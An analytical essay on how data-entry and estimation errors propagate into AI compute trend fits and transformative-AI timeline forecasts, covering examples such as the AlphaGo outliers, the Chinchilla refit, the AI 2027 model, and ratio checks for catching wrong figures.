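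Sixteen models spaced evenly over six years are 0.4 years apart and lie 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and so on up to 3.0 years on each side of the mean date. The squares of these distances add up to 54.4. If the last model's compute is off by one OOM, the slope changes by 1 × 3.0 ÷ 54.4 = 0.055 OOMs a year.

With 98 models over 12 years, the last model is 6 years from the mean date, but the squares add up to about 1,200, so the change is only 0.005. The two cases have the size and approximate slope of two trends that Sevilla and colleagues fitted in 2022, one for the largest models since late 2015 and one for all models since 2010:

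| | 16 models over 6 years | 98 models over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Correct slope (OOMs a year) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Change in slope from one tenfold error | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Correct doubling time | 9.0 months | 5.16 months |
| Doubling time if the last model is 10× too high | 7.9 months | 5.12 months |
| Doubling time if the last model is 10× too low | 10.5 months | 5.20 months |
| Shift in a date 5 years after the last model | 1.1 years earlier or 1.5 years later | About 1 month either way |

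In the last row, the error both tilts the line and slightly changes its height. Even with only 16 models, the date moves by about half the 2.5 years it would move if the forecast started from the model with the wrong value alone.

Tenfold errors in several models partly cancel out. If 5 of the 98 models had such errors, at random dates and in random directions, the slope would typically change by about 1%.

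A single error matters even less in Epoch AI's current data. Epoch AI fits a line to 428 notable models published since 2010 and finds that training compute grew 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The same page lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 3.3 times the older estimate from benchmark scores. If the models were evenly spaced in time, that revision would change the 5.4-month doubling time by about three hours.

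The page's headline growth figure is 4.4×, not 4.7×, a difference about 30 times as large as the effect of a tenfold error in the newest entry.

### What the error bars of 2022 allowed for

Sevilla and colleagues calculated their error bars with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting a trend to many altered copies of the data. They made 1,000 copies by drawing models at random from the dataset, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. In each copy, they also multiplied every compute figure by a random factor between ½ and 2. For the 98 models since 2010, the doubling time was 5.6 months, and the middle 95% of the bootstrap results ran from 5.0 to 6.2 months.

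The random factor has a standard deviation of 0.17 orders of magnitude, much smaller than the errors Epoch AI later allowed for. Even Epoch's Confident label implies a standard deviation of about 0.30, and its Speculative label implies 0.91.

Independent errors in the dataset hardly affect the long trend. The models scatter around the trend line by about 1.5 OOMs, mostly because some projects are far larger than others. When independent errors are added to that scatter, their squares add, so giving every model a Speculative-sized error would raise the scatter to about 1.7 OOMs. The interval for the doubling time would widen only to about 4.9 to 6.3 months. These figures overstate the effect, because the existing scatter already includes any random errors in the dataset, and redrawing the models takes them into account.

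The trend for the largest models is more sensitive to these errors. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 9.9 months from 16 models, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. A second table, with 19 models, gives 10.7 months. The models lie within about 0.4 OOM of the trend line, so errors as large as those in estimates labeled Speculative would more than double the scatter. The upper limit for the doubling time would then rise from 17 months to several years.

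The small scatter is also evidence, though only weak evidence, that the real errors were smaller than 0.9 OOM. If 16 figures had independent errors of that size, they would be very unlikely to lie so close to a line. The evidence is weak because Sevilla and colleagues picked these models for having much more compute than others of their time, so a large model with an underestimated figure would have ended up in the other group.

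Neither version of the bootstrap can detect an error that all the figures share, or one that grows with time, because all 1,000 datasets are redrawn from the same biased data.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two 2017 versions of DeepMind's Go-playing program, show how much a pair of extreme points can change a short trend. By analysts' counts at the time, both used far more compute than any earlier model. Epoch AI once described them as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times the compute of any earlier model.

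Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to record-setting models, meaning those with more compute than every earlier model. For 2016 to 2022 their results were:

| | Models | Doubling time | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 7 | 8.5 months (in the table), one year (in the text) | 66% |
| Without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 93% |

The number of record-setters rises when the two are left out, because they had kept later models from counting as records.

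The paper gives two conflicting doubling times for the trend with the AlphaGo models included, 8.5 months and one year. A hundredfold rise takes 4.7 years at the first rate and 6.6 years at the second, compared with 4.2 years without the two models. The 8.5-month figure is probably right, because the same row of the table has the fitted line rising from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, about 250-fold, in six years. A one-year doubling time would give a rise of only about 60-fold over that period.

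The two models slow the trend because their values are very high and come early in the period, so the slope formula multiplies a large positive deviation by a negative distance from the mean date. In a dataset that ended in 2018, they would come late in the period and make the same trend steeper.

The two AlphaGo models affected the results again when Epoch AI updated the trends in 2024, this time for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by compute when they came out. A single line from 2010 to 2024 gave growth of 5.3× a year whether or not the AlphaGo models were included. But the data fit better if growth was allowed to change at some date, and in that fit the two models, in Epoch's words, "single-handedly warp the trend." Growth after the break in 2018 was 3.3× a year with them (90% interval 2.8 to 4.1) and 4.2× without them (3.6 to 4.9). A thousandfold rise takes 5.8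 years at the first rate and 4.8 at the second.

If a trend line can bend, each side of the bend is fitted to fewer points, so each point has more influence. Using a more flexible curve to capture recent changes therefore makes a forecast more sensitive to single errors.

Epoch AI left the two models out because, unlike most modern systems, they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. The exclusion was a judgement about which models belong in the trend, and nobody had suggested that the figures were wrong.

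Epoch's later list of 428 models gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master. The earlier description put both at "over 10²³", which is at least 150 and 290 times higher, respectively. The list includes no reason for the revision.

The likely reason is a change in what counts as training. DeepMind trained the full version of AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million steps of 2,048 board positions each. The network had about 80 layers, each applying 256 filters of 3 × 3 points to 256 channels on a 19 × 19 board. The standard formula for such layers gives:

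- One pass through the network: 80 × 2 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 361 = 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP
- All training steps, forward and backward: 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ × 2,048 × 3.1 million = 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is exactly the new figure, so it almost certainly covers only the network updates and excludes the simulated games. If so, the gap of more than two orders of magnitude comes from different definitions.

On the new figures, neither program would have set a record, because Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, is in the same list at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. There would have been no dispute over whether to include the AlphaGo models in the record-setting trend.

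### Why OpenAI found 3.4 months and others 5.7

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known estimate of compute growth, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero. Four years later, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022.

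Over five years, OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months produces 140 times as much growth as the later trend's 5.7 months, a difference of about two OOMs. In a 2022 report, Lohn and Musser projected training costs from the 3.4-month figure and concluded that such growth could not last.

Most of the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months comes from the years covered, and the rest from the choice of models, not from a calculation error by OpenAI. When Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2. They had 31 models in that period, while OpenAI's whole analysis had 15.

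The breakdown by period has a strange feature:

| Period | All models | Regular models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Both periods together | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months |

In every column, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part, because the second line starts below the end of the first and a single line through both periods therefore rises more slowly. For all models, the first line reaches about 10²¹ FLOP at the end of 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is 20 times lower. This drop occurs because the AlphaGo programs tilted the first line upwards, and probably also because the later data contain a larger share of modest projects, not because the typical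 model in the dataset suddenly shrank.

Choosing which models to include can thus change a trend more than a tenfold error in one of them. Sevilla and colleagues selected older models partly by citations, but relied on their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to be cited. They also expected a larger dataset to contain more small recent models than small old ones, because obscure old papers are harder to find.

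A tenfold error moves a trend most when the trend is drawn from only two points. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 in 2020 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017, a doubling time of about 53 months. With Epoch's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much, and the doubling time is 3.5 months. OpenAI's trend also depends on AlphaGo Zero. Its 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in five years is one doubling every 3.3 months, which nearly matches the trend OpenAI fitted. On Epoch's current figures, the rise is about 1,400-fold, or one doubling every 5.8 months.

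Epoch AI's 2024 update included a test of how well such trends predict, using only models from before GPT-3. Training compute for those models grew 3.2× a year across all notable models and 6.9× a year across frontier models. Starting from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, these rates predict 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a leading model in March 2023. The recorded estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, is near the middle of that range, but the range covers almost a factor of ten after less than three years, even with no wrong entries in the data.

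### Errors that more data can't remove

Random errors matter less as a dataset grows, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Epoch AI relies on this, stating that its trend assumes unbiased estimates. That assumption can fail in at least three ways.

**The errors can drift over time.** If the average overestimate grows by d OOMs each year, the fitted slope is too high by d, however many models there are. Suppose estimates for frontier models were right on average in 2020 but had drifted steadily to twice the true values by 2026. A factor of two is 0.30 OOMs, so the drift is 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05 OOMs a year, and true growth of 5× a year would look like 5.6×. If the estimates had reached ten times the true values by 2026, it would look like 7.3×.

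An abrupt change has a similar effect. If every figure in the second half of the 16-model example were double its true value, the slope would rise by 0.07 OOMs a year, more than if one model's figure were ten times its true value.

Drift is plausible because developers now disclose less. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023, and estimates that were once based on hardware or published token counts are now based on benchmark scores and remarks about cost. The direction of any drift is unclear. Estimates from benchmark scores should be too high for newer models, but the one for GPT-4.5 was apparently too low.

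**Records favour overestimates.** A model counts as a record-setter if its recorded compute is the highest so far, and an overestimate makes that more likely. Imagine ten models that all used the same amount of compute, with independent errors in their recorded figures. On average, the highest of the ten figures is too high by 1.54 standard deviations:

| Label of all ten models | Average overestimate of the highest figure |
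|---|---|
| Confident | 2.9× |
| Likely | 8.6× |
| Speculative | 25× |

Real models differ in size, so the true effect is smaller. An overestimate also causes lasting error, because it keeps later models with correct figures from counting as records. The AlphaGo programs had the same effect on later models.

If this bias stayed constant, it would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But if the estimates for the leading models went from Confident to Speculative over six years, the bias would grow by 0.16 orders of magnitude a year in this example, and growth of 5× a year would look like 7.2×. Sevilla and colleagues also warned against fitting trends to record-setters, but for the broader reason that outliers dominate them.

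Epoch AI reduces the problem by using the ten largest models, since one overestimate takes up only one place and leaves the other nine open. It tried every cut-off from 1 to 20 and found fairly stable growth rates, and a separate Epoch AI analysis found no significant differences between the top 5, 10 and 15. These tests show that the cut-off matters little, but they can't reveal whether the largest models' figures are too high as a group.

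**Errors in compute flatten any line that uses compute to predict something else.** So far compute has been on the vertical axis, where random errors add scatter but leave the slope right on average. Many studies put it on the horizontal axis, for example to learn how much test scores rise with each tenfold increase in compute. There, random errors spread the points out sideways, and the fitted line becomes too shallow:

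measured slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values of log₁₀ compute, and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose scores really rise by 10 points for each OOM of compute. The fitted line would then show:

| Label of all the compute figures | Models' true compute varies by 1 OOM (standard deviation) | By 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9.2 points | 9.8 points |
| Likely | 7.3 points | 9.2 points |
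| Speculative | 5.5 points | 8.3 points |

Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help, but including both very small and very large ones does. The shallow line is still right for estimating a model's score from an equally uncertain compute figure, but not for forecasting what more compute will achieve. With Likely figures and the narrower range, a 20-point gain would seem to need 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 2, making the predicted date a year too late if compute grows fivefold annually.

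The same flattening can make progress in algorithms look too fast. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) models accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, as depending on compute, the amount of training data and the year, which stands in for better algorithms. It estimates that new algorithms halve the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months.

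The halving time depends on the ratio of two coefficients, 0.159 for each year and 0.154 for each unit of log compute. Without any correction, it is about 8 months. If errors in the compute figures had shrunk the compute coefficient by a fifth, the correct coefficient would be 0.193 and the halving time about 10 months. The true halving time would probably be even longer, because compute grew over the same years, so the year coefficient would include some of compute's effect.

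The distortion is probably small here. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated compute from each network's design, the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it, which is usually the more accurate method. Their 95% interval for the halving time, 4 to 25 months, is also much wider than any correction of this size. A study of today's closed language models would have less reliable compute figures and a narrower range of model sizes, and both make the flattening worse.

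## Do full timeline models survive errors in their inputs?

To predict when advanced AI will arrive, forecasters usually combine compute, algorithmic progress, benchmark results and their own judgement in one model. These models mostly withstand a tenfold error in one recorded figure, which moves the predicted date by a couple of months to about a year and a half. But correcting a growth rate, fixing bugs or changing the model's structure has moved the date by years.

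### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody had built such a system, so Cotra used comparisons with biology. The smallest is the computation one human brain performs while growing up, and the largest is that of all nervous systems over the course of evolution:

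- One brain: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP
- Evolution: about 10⁴¹ FLOP

The two figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would take 24 years to get from the smaller to the larger, and a tenfold error equals 17 months of that growth. GPT-4's estimated training compute is already about 20 times the smaller figure.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low. Spreading the probability reduces the effect of an error in any one anchor. If an anchor with a weight of 10% were ten times too high, the average requirement, measured in orders of magnitude, would be only 0.1 too high, or less than two months of growth at the same rate. An error in the brain's computing speed would matter more, because most of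 the anchors depend on it.

With a range this wide, the method is better at ruling out extreme dates than at picking one. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* calls the method the best available for its time and links to a follow-up arguing that the method bounds timelines rather than pinpointing them.

Cotra's median was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, though many of the report's other assumptions held up. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which took its compute requirement from the same method and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, shows how much growth rates matter. It first predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to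 *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). At fivefold annual growth, an error in the starting level alone would have to be seven orders of magnitude to move a date by ten years.

### The Chinchilla constants

Some inputs are themselves the result of a fit, and the fit can be wrong even if the data are right. The best-known case is DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the source of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models for it, and one of their three methods fitted this formula:

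loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The best model size is proportional to compute raised to the power a, where a = β ÷ (α + β). If a is 0.5, parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant.

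Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt part of the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the colour. This gave them 245 training runs, of which they left out five outliers. Their fit differed from the published one:

| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
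| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Width of the interval for a | 0.001 | About 0.05 |
| Best tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The fivefold difference in *B* isn't statistically significant, although it looks like the worst discrepancy. The clearest sign of a mistake was the confidence interval for *a*. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs to get an interval that narrow, but it probably had fewer than 500.

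Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them up. Averaging made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it had found the best fit. It also stopped too early when DeepMind refitted resampled data to calculate the interval. Each refit barely moved from its starting values, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

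The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The formula raises the number of tokens to this power, so with 10¹¹ tokens the rounding makes the data term 13% too large. The rounding accounts for most of the poor fit, but not for the 70 tokens per parameter, which come from stopping too early.

The recommended ratio was 3.5 times too high, or about half an order of magnitude. This had little practical effect, because DeepMind got about 20 tokens per parameter from its other two methods and trained Chinchilla at that ratio. Using a ratio of 70 to estimate GPT-4's size from its compute would give about 220 billion parameters instead of 420 billion, since the estimate depends on the square root of the ratio.

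Extrapolation makes the error larger because the two fits also have different exponents. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the published constants imply about 110 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 15. The gap reaches a factor of ten at roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. But the refit is also uncertain at this scale. For models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

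The Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found errors in how the replication had extracted data from the chart. These errors probably didn't affect the main conclusion, because Sun and Xiao's *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) got much the same result from a different chart in the DeepMind paper. It decoded 115 points automatically from the drawing instructions in the file and found an interval about 0.045 wide around a value of 0.50.

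### Which input errors change a scaling law?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested the Chinchilla fit by corrupting its inputs. They had noticed that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. Correcting this made no meaningful difference, so they tried larger errors.

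Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor, from 0.001 to 1,000, changed the best number of tokens per parameter but left its trend flat. The exceptions were the two smallest factors, where the fit failed. An error of three orders of magnitude can therefore leave the exponents unchanged if it is the same for every model.

Adding the same number to every count distorted the fit much more. In the most extreme case, Schaeffer and colleagues added 40 million parameters to each model, which nearly doubled the smallest (42 million) but increased the largest by less than 0.3%. α rose from about 0.35 to 0.48. With β unchanged, the recommended tokens per parameter would then increase 3.5-fold over four orders of magnitude of compute.

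Something similar had happened in practice. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that implied using larger models and less data than Chinchilla's later law did. In a 2024 analysis cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding tables, which Chinchilla's counts included. Including them raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. Leaving them out changes the slope of the trend because they make up a larger share of small models than of large ones.

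### AI 2027 and the 15-nanosecond test

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a timelines model alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of a top company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply.

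The forecasters gave 40 to 45% of the probability to a curve that grows faster than exponentially. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however large n becomes, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. A physicist who writes as titotal pointed this out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon.

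Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at 10 years. Counting that as 20,000 working hours, and leaving out the model's other adjustments, the time to reach it is:

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1.5 minutes | 88 months | 39 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

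On the faster curve, a tenfold error in the starting horizon moves the date by under two and a half months, compared with 15 months on an ordinary exponential. This insensitivity is a flaw, because the curve has even a useless AI, one that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, overtaking the best engineers within four years. The date depends almost entirely on the length of the first doubling and how much shorter each later one is. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the limit would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30 months. The original model treated the 10% as certain.

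A Reddit user ran the full simulation, which also includes slower curves, with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) argues that doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. With the model's numbers, starting at 1.5 minutes would then delay the date by 19 months, and starting at 15 nanoseconds would delay it by about 160 years.

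This is a good answer to the thought experiment, but it doesn't cover measurement errors. If METR had recorded every horizon ten times too high, correcting the error would leave the measured doubling time at 4.5 months. Putting the corrected data into the model would still move the date by only about two months.

The choice of curve matters far more. The critique fits two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They match the data about equally well, but by 2030 one has reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Better data on past models might not settle which curve is right, because they differ mainly in the future.

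A bug also had a larger effect than the tenfold error on the faster curve. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.1 and would speed it up by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point between the present and superhuman coders, the code used a factor of 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains (0.1 and 7.5), which gives a factor of 1.87. The critique exposed the problem by running the model backwards to 2022, which gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed research down.

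Fixing this bug alone delayed the median by 9 months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The dispute also uncovered a data-entry error in a chart on the *AI 2027* website, which listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15. The simulations used the correct figure, and using the wrong one would have shifted the forecast by only one doubling time.

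### Rerunning the forecasts

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. They wrote that these changes moved their views more than the new evidence since April did. This supports the view that structural assumptions affect forecasts far more than errors in the data do. Many of the remaining inputs are intuitive guesses, which can differ by more than any likely data-entry error. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, recalls a disagreement with Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who had estimated that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4.

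Within months, however, new data moved the dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reran the new model with METR's revised time horizons and three newly measured systems: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The milestone was now an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

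The update doesn't separate the effect of METR's revision from that of other changes. The forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because of the revision and partly because of the new systems. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, after Opus 4.6 impressed him.

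A simple exponential gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, and counting 2,000 working hours to a year:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 68 months | 49 months |
| 1 year | 59 months | 43 months |

The shorter doubling time accounts for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total change, depending on which change is made first. A few recent models largely determine that doubling time, so near-term forecasts depend heavily on the newest data. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to six models spread evenly over 18 months, and the last model's measured horizon is twice its true value. A true doubling time of 4 months would then look like 3.5, and a forecast date 43 months away would move about six months earlier. By contrast, METR's March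 2026 correction shifts the date by little more than a month at most if it affects only the starting level. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), such analysis choices matter more as models run out of hard tasks.

Other forecasters read the recent trend differently. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's revision, estimated growth at about 10-fold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and said this suggested AGI could be about three years away. A thousandfold rise would take 3 years at the recent rate and 6.3 years at the earlier one. But the post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

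By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred a different input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate:

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂(gain needed ÷ gain today)

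Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 today, that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months. These estimates put the automated coder 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months away, in about May 2028.

Today's uplift is much harder to measure than a parameter count. A METR study estimated an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4, which the forecasters suspect is too high. The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, could be from 0.04 to 3, a range of nearly two orders of magnitude. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the low end gives a forecast of 44 months and the high end gives 13.

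Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But the three methods aren't fully independent, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all of them. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception, but acknowledge that they may still have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

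## How are wrong figures caught, and what checks exist?

A reader with a calculator can find many tenfold errors. But most checks compare one number with another, so they miss errors that both numbers share. Agreement between two estimates is therefore reassuring only if one could be wrong without the other being wrong in the same way.

### Dividing compute by parameters and tokens

Dividing a language model's training compute by its number of parameters and then by its number of training tokens should give about 6. A result outside the usual range of 5 to 8 needs an explanation.

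A forum reader checked a table in *GPT-4 Predictions*, a LessWrong post written shortly before GPT-4 came out. The table lists the best amounts of compute and data for models of different sizes, averaged from three tables in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. The reader divided compute by the product of model size and data, and got 6 in every row except three, where the results were 0.6, 60 and 2.75.

The author first replied that 6 is only a rule of thumb and that the table was more trustworthy because it came from experiments. The reader answered that two of the three discrepancies were exactly tenfold, which suggested a typo. This was nearly right, as the author had skipped the row for 1 billion parameters, which shifted the table by an order of magnitude.

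Nobody in the discussion explained the third discrepancy, and the table still contains it:

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 9.91 × 10²³ | 2.43 trillion | 6.1 |
| 175 billion | 3.22 × 10²⁴ | 6.67 trillion | 2.8 |
| 280 billion | 1.90 × 10²⁵ | 11.03 trillion | 6.2 |

The odd ratio probably comes from another tenfold typo, which averaging reduced to a factor of 2.2. Averaging alone can't explain it, because all three source figures are for 175 billion parameters, so the average compute should still be 6 × 175 billion × 6.67 trillion = 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Entering one figure as 1.26 × 10²⁴ instead of 1.26 × 10²⁵ would lower the average to 3.2 × 10²⁴, which would account for the gap. The other two figures would then average 4.2 × 10²⁴, close to the 4.41 × 10²⁴ that the post quotes from the Chinchilla paper for a model of this size.

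The mistake had a small effect on the post's forecast. The author expected GPT-4 to use 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP and read off a size of about 200 billion parameters. With 7.0 × 10²⁴ in the middle row, the same method gives about 160 billion.

Elsewhere, the post gives GPT-2 1.5 billion parameters, 15 billion training tokens and 1/200 of GPT-3's compute. With those figures, the ratio of compute to parameters times tokens is 70, which is too high. Another reader pointed out that Epoch AI's dataset had a guess of 3 billion tokens repeated 100 times, or 300 billion in total, which lowers the ratio to 3.5.

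Repeated data can push the ratio much higher. In an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters whose developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. Anyone who recorded only the 61 billion tokens would get a ratio of nearly 1,000.

The size of the ratio often points to the kind of mistake:

| Ratio | Likely explanation | Example |
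|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | The figures are consistent | Llama 3.1 405B (6.0) |
| 0.6 or 60 | Someone lost or added a decimal place | The LessWrong table |
| 0.006 or 6,000 | Someone confused millions with billions, or billions with trillions | 15 million tokens entered for 15 billion |
| Well below 6 | The parameter count is the total for a sparse model | DeepSeek-V2 (0.5) |
| Hundreds or more | The token count leaves out repeated passes | The Commission's 2.6-billion-parameter model (nearly 1,000) |

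DeepSeek-V2's compute figure is right, although its 0.5 looks very much like a lost decimal place. Changing the figure by a factor of ten would introduce an error, so it helps to check whether a model is sparse before reporting a mistake.

The test can't catch a wrong parameter or token count if someone calculated the compute from those same counts, because the ratio is then 6 whether or not they are right.

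### Estimating the same thing twice

If a developer has published both a model's size and the hardware used to train it, a reader can estimate its training compute by both usual methods. If the estimates differ by more than a factor of two or three, an input or an assumption is probably wrong. This comparison reveals the problems with the figures for ImageGPT and the original Transformer, and a similar one could have caught the error in the estimated carbon footprint of Google's architecture search.

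In another example, the European Commission's annex estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models. One of them, "Model H", is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train. The Commission assumed that the chips ran at half their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Model H would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total by the counting method. No other model with a token count in the annex used more than 36 trillion. If Model H also used 36 trillion, its compute was 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the chips ran at about 17% of their peak. The Commission's estimate, which appears in its guidance to developers on making such estimates, is therefore probably at least three times too high.

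The error has little practical effect. The eight estimates help justify a threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model, and without Model H they still range from 7.5 × 10²² to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Researchers can check a benchmark score by running the test again. Epoch AI does this for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compares its results under standard conditions with the scores that developers report. The comparison can reveal differences in prompts or software as well as typing mistakes. It can't reveal a wrong answer key, because both runs use the same one. FrontierMath's faulty questions affected both Epoch's scores and OpenAI's.

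Two records can also disagree because of real events rather than bad bookkeeping. Epoch AI compared trade data for April 2024 to June 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks this sixfold gap is consistent with chip smuggling, though it doesn't prove it.

### Checking the figure against the hardware

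A training run can't perform more operations than its chips can deliver. The check is:

implied utilisation = claimed compute ÷ (number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Anything over 100% is impossible. Values above about 75% or below 10% are suspicious.

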